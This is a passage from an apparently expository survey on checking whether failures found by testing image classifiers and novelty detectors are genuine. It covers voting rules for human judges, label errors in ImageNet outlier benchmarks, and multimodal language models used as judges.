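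Automatic measures of image quality ranked NCF first, although people found its changes the most obvious. On one measure, a Fréchet distance similar to FID, NCF scored 147 and AdvPP scored 1,865. Lower scores mean the images are closer to the originals. Part of that gap probably comes from sample size. Such distances tend to be larger when they are calculated from few images, and AdvPP succeeded on only about 240 photographs, compared with more than 2,700 for NCF. Attack papers often compare FID scores without correcting for this.

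### Majority, unanimity and consensus

When several people judge the same picture, researchers need a rule for combining their answers. Song and colleagues took the majority answer of five judges, the bird-or-bicycle contest required all three judges to agree, and Riccio and Tonella used two judges and discarded every picture on which they disagreed.

Suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of pictures, independently of the others, when asked whether a picture is valid.

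| Rule | Invalid pictures accepted | Valid pictures lost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Two judges, disagreements discarded | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| Three judges, unanimous | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Unanimity is the better rule for proving that a failure exists, while a majority vote is better for counting failures when invalid pictures are rare. A search can return mostly invalid candidates, even when people can recognise what the pictures show. Only 9% of the recognisable house numbers from one of Riccio and Tonella's tools still showed the intended digit. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are invalid, a majority vote accepts 25 of them along with 97 of the 100 genuine failures, so a fifth of the confirmed failures are false. Unanimity accepts about one invalid picture, but only 73 of the genuine failures.

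Discarding the pictures that assessors disagree on has another drawback, because those pictures are not a random sample. Riccio and Tonella's two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of the house numbers, depending on the tool. The rest were probably the least clear, so the published rates describe the easier pictures.

The calculation also assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated, but often they are related. ImageNet labels one of its snakes a Saharan horned viper. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that it is a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell apart from the viper. They settled the matter with a reverse image search that led to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Ten crowd workers might well have agreed on the wrong species, in which case neither a majority vote nor a unanimity rule would have caught the error.

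Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. Their seven annotators trained together, kept a shared table of class definitions and discussed difficult cases. Discussion raises questions that a vote hides, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. But if the group agrees on a wrong definition of a class, every annotator will give the same wrong answer for every picture of that class. None of the annotators was a wildlife expert, and all came from Europe, which Volkov and colleagues list among the likely sources of bias.

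### How a 1% labelling error becomes a third of the misses

A novelty detector might miss 2% of real outliers and accept 95% of inliers. Its test set might have 10,000 inputs labeled as outliers, 1% of which are actually inliers.

- Of the 9,900 real outliers, the detector accepts 2%, or 198.
- Of the 100 mislabelled inliers, it accepts 95%, or 95.

The test therefore reports 293 misses, and 95 of them, or 32%, are label errors. In general, if c is the share of mislabelled inliers, a the share of inliers the detector accepts and m its true miss rate, the false share of the apparent misses is

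c·a / (c·a + (1 − c)·m).

The measured miss rate is 2.9% instead of 2%, a difference few readers would worry about. It matters much more to anyone who wants to look at the misses themselves, because the detector was correct on one in three of those pictures.

The better the detector, the larger the share of apparent misses that are label errors. If the true miss rate falls to 0.2%, the test still produces 95 false misses but only about 20 real ones, so 83% of the apparent misses are label errors.

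A search has a similar effect, because it looks for the lowest novelty scores and does not stop at the threshold. Suppose it keeps only pictures that score lower than half of all inliers. It would keep about 50 of the 100 mislabelled inliers. If it also keeps 0.2% of the real outliers, or about 20 pictures, then 72% of what it returns is mislabelled. A search with a generator can do even worse if the generator can draw inliers, because it can keep producing more of them as the search lowers the score, while the share of inliers in a fixed collection cannot grow.

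The 95% in this example depends on the mislabelled inliers looking like ordinary ones. In practice, they are often small, half hidden or in the background, and a detector may flag many of them.

### Outliers that were not outliers

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-O, a collection of 2,000 photographs, by searching for pictures that a novelty detector misses, without using a generator. They started with the full ImageNet collection, which has around 22,000 classes, and removed the pictures belonging to ImageNet-1K. They then ran a ResNet-50 classifier on the rest, with low confidence as the novelty score, and kept the pictures it labelled confidently. Graduate students who had memorised the class list picked out the visually clear ones by hand. This and building a companion collection took several months.

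Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each of eleven outlier collections that researchers had been using to test ImageNet detectors, leaving out the few they could not decide on. They found inliers in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O pictures they sampled.

| Outlier collection | Pictures that contained an inlier |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
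| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from the class names. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield", while ImageNet-1K has one called "hay", and pictures of police dogs mostly show German shepherds, another known class. Others come from the scene, as when a photograph of a table knife includes a plate, or a picture of a striped texture shows a zebra. Ruling out the known classes is harder than confirming that a picture shows a bird, because a judge has to remember a thousand classes, know what each one includes, and search the whole picture for them.

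ImageNet-O had a smaller share of errors than the other collections drawn from the larger ImageNet, which ranged from about 27% to 53%, even though selecting confident predictions should have concentrated the errors, by the same arithmetic as above. The students probably removed many inliers but left too many in.

Errors of this kind can make a weaker system score better than a stronger one. One photograph shows a flying fox, an outlier, with oranges in the background. A strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges, so the result counted as a miss. The weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that its detector flagged the picture, which counted as a success. On Species, more than 85% of a strong detector's apparent misses contained known classes.

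A perfect detector that accepted 95% of all inliers would seem to miss about 57% of Places, because many of the pictures in that collection contain inliers. In a newer test, described in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), the best of 21 detectors had a miss rate of 25.3% on Places. A detector can score below the perfect detector's 57% only by flagging pictures that contain inliers. The test counts these false alarms as successes, so choosing the detector with the lowest miss rate favours detectors that make them.

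The differences between detectors grew after cleaning. Removing the inliers from Species lowered the FPR@95 of a confidence-based detector by 25.6 percentage points and that of a Mahalanobis-distance detector by 33.2. Real misses remained. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on NINCO, their hand-checked collection, still accepted 84% of doughnuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels, and 98% of Galápagos fur seals. The seals are hard for people too, but another classifier, trained on the larger set of ImageNet classes, named 92% of them correctly, so the pictures contain enough information to identify them.

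Some failures can be confirmed without judges. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, such as plain black, white or grey rectangles. A Mahalanobis detector built on the network ConvNeXt accepted every black image, though nobody could mistake one for an ImageNet object. A covered or broken camera could produce the same picture.

The companion collection, ImageNet-A, is further evidence that selecting a model's failures also collects mislabeled images. It contains photographs of known classes that ResNet-50 got wrong. For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs, used automatic filters to reduce them to 1,452, and chose 80 of those by hand.

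Volkov and colleagues took the pictures on which two dissimilar models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. The rate was 14.8% for ImageNet-A and 2.6% for ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrected labels. Some of that difference must have causes other than selection for failure, since the rate was also 11% to 13% for two collections that nobody had selected that way. The estimate also assumes that the two models share mistakes equally often on every collection, which is doubtful for pictures chosen because they fool a model.

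### Finding outliers inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues used label errors as a source of outliers. Some ImageNet photographs show none of the thousand classes, although the people who originally checked them thought they did. For example, a photograph of a fish called a Denison barb was labeled "electric ray". Because these photographs fooled people, they should also be hard for a novelty detector.

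The starting point was 2,597 photographs to which Volkov and colleagues' project had assigned no class. For each one, the annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description of the picture from GPT-5.4,
- the results of a reverse image search,
- the original label,
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the picture,
- the known classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label.

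Two annotators independently decided whether each picture was an outlier, an inlier or ambiguous. To call it an outlier, they had to name what it showed and find no known class anywhere in it. Their verdict was final if they agreed; otherwise a third annotator joined them, and the picture counted as ambiguous unless all three reached the same conclusion.

This produced 655 outliers from 522 classes, 962 inliers and 980 ambiguous pictures. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of the photographs as showing no ImageNet class and the rest as "uncertain". The new check found an ImageNet class in 197 of the 474, or 42%. The earlier annotators were trained, had model suggestions and had worked with the class list for months, so this is strong evidence that people make many mistakes when they have to rule out a thousand classes.

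No combination of model and novelty detector had an FPR@95 below 51%, and detectors based on ordinary ImageNet classifiers did no better than 64%. The best result came from SigLIP2, a model like CLIP, with a list of about 24,600 names of possible outliers, most suggested by a language model. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave SigLIP2 the correct names of the 522 outlier classes, FPR@95 fell to 6.0%. No real detector would have that list, but the result shows that SigLIP2 could tell the outlier pictures from pictures of the known classes when it had the right names.

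This result also gives the new labels some support. If many of the pictures had really shown known classes, SigLIP2 would probably have kept matching them to the known names. The support is limited because SigLIP2 could repeat a mistake that the annotators made while using similar models. Both annotators saw the same evidence, including the same GPT-5.4 description, so their agreement was not fully independent. Rozumnyi and colleagues do not report an outside audit of the 655 pictures.

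A few wrong labels would not matter much when failure rates are this high. The classifier EVA-02 had an FPR@95 of 65.0% with its best detector. If 5% of the pictures were really inliers and the detector accepted 95% of those, the true rate would still be about 63%. The contamination formula gives the largest correction for detectors that rarely fail.

However, the 65% does not estimate how often a detector fails in use, because more than half of the pictures show close relatives of a known class, such as another breed of dog, and all of them had already passed as inliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the outliers in NINCO to be varied as well as difficult, and the best rate for the same classifier on that dataset was 16.9%.

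The 655 pictures also distorted the inlier side of the measurement. Until someone removed them, tests that used the ImageNet validation photographs counted them as inliers. FPR@95 allows a detector to flag 5% of inliers, so one that correctly flagged all 655 would have used up 1.3 of those five percentage points.

### Machines as judges

Human judging is slow and expensive. One *SCOOTER* study costs about £215 per attack, while having GPT-4o rate 2,966 pictures costs about $5. Researchers have therefore tried to automate it, first with novelty detectors and more recently with multimodal language models.

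Riccio and Tonella compared their human verdicts with those of DAIV and SelfOracle, the two reconstruction-based detectors described earlier. The comparison covered only whether a picture was recognisable as something from the task, not whether it had kept its label. On average, the detectors matched people 78% of the time. Because people accepted most of the pictures, a program that accepted everything would have matched them about 88% of the time, averaged over the same tools and tasks.

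The detectors rejected some valid inputs and accepted some invalid ones. One tool adds patches of light or random pixels to handwritten digits, and DAIV flagged 65 of the 75 that people could read, because ordinary MNIST digits have a clean black background. Both detectors accepted every ImageNet picture, including the four mentioned earlier in which people saw no real object. Riccio and Tonella think that a model trained on such varied photographs learns to rebuild almost any texture, whether or not the textures form an object.

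Multimodal language models have more knowledge to draw on, but their reliability varies widely. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, a machine judge agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated pictures. On 117 questions that required specific evidence from the picture, agreement was 68.4% when the model answered directly and 91.5% when the procedure tied its answer to that evidence.

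*Modality Maturity Index* (2026) is less encouraging. Its machine judge agreed with people on 70.8% of outputs overall and 66.5% of images. Two judges answering at random would have agreed about half the time. Agreement also depends on which model is the judge. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tested four judges against expert labels on 2,400 outputs from image generators, using a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best judge scored 0.81 and the worst 0.47.

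When real failures are rare, even a judge with 95% accuracy confirms too many false ones. Suppose a search returns 1,000 candidates, 50 of them genuine, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of both the genuine and the false candidates. It would confirm about 48 genuine failures and about 48 false ones.

Asking several models whether a failure is real doesn't necessarily help, because they may all make the same mistake, just as crowd workers might all misname the same snake. The three machine judges in *GenOlympiad* agreed with one another on more than 96% of the questions, slightly more often than the benchmark's judge agreed with people.

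Shared mistakes are a particular danger when the system under test is also a vision-language model. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes two ways a judge can reward an answer that contradicts the picture. It can misperceive the picture, or perceive it correctly but still fail to mark the answer down. A judge with the first fault could mistake a terraced hillside for a dam and dismiss a real failure as a correct answer.

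GPT-4o had similar trouble in *SCOOTER*. It rated 95.8% of the unaltered photographs as real and recognised most of the altered pictures from four of the attacks, but only 29.5% of those from AdvPP, which people also found hardest. It would have been useful as a first screen for rejecting crude attacks, but would have misled researchers about AdvPP. The leading models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4o and may do better.

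Models have been more useful as assistants to human judges. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had their trained annotators recheck ImageNet pictures on which they and GPT-4o had disagreed. The annotators saw GPT-4o's answer among several suggestions, without knowing where each came from. In about half of the single-object cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. They kept their own labels in the rest, so accepting GPT-4o's answer every time would have introduced many new errors.

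Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone now labels pictures better than untrained, non-expert crowd workers, and that people working with a model do better than either. This combination suits the thousand-class problem because the model can suggest a known class that the annotator has forgotten, and the annotator can check whether it is in the picture. The suggestions may still influence annotators who don't know their source, so a careful study would also have annotators judge some pictures without suggestions.
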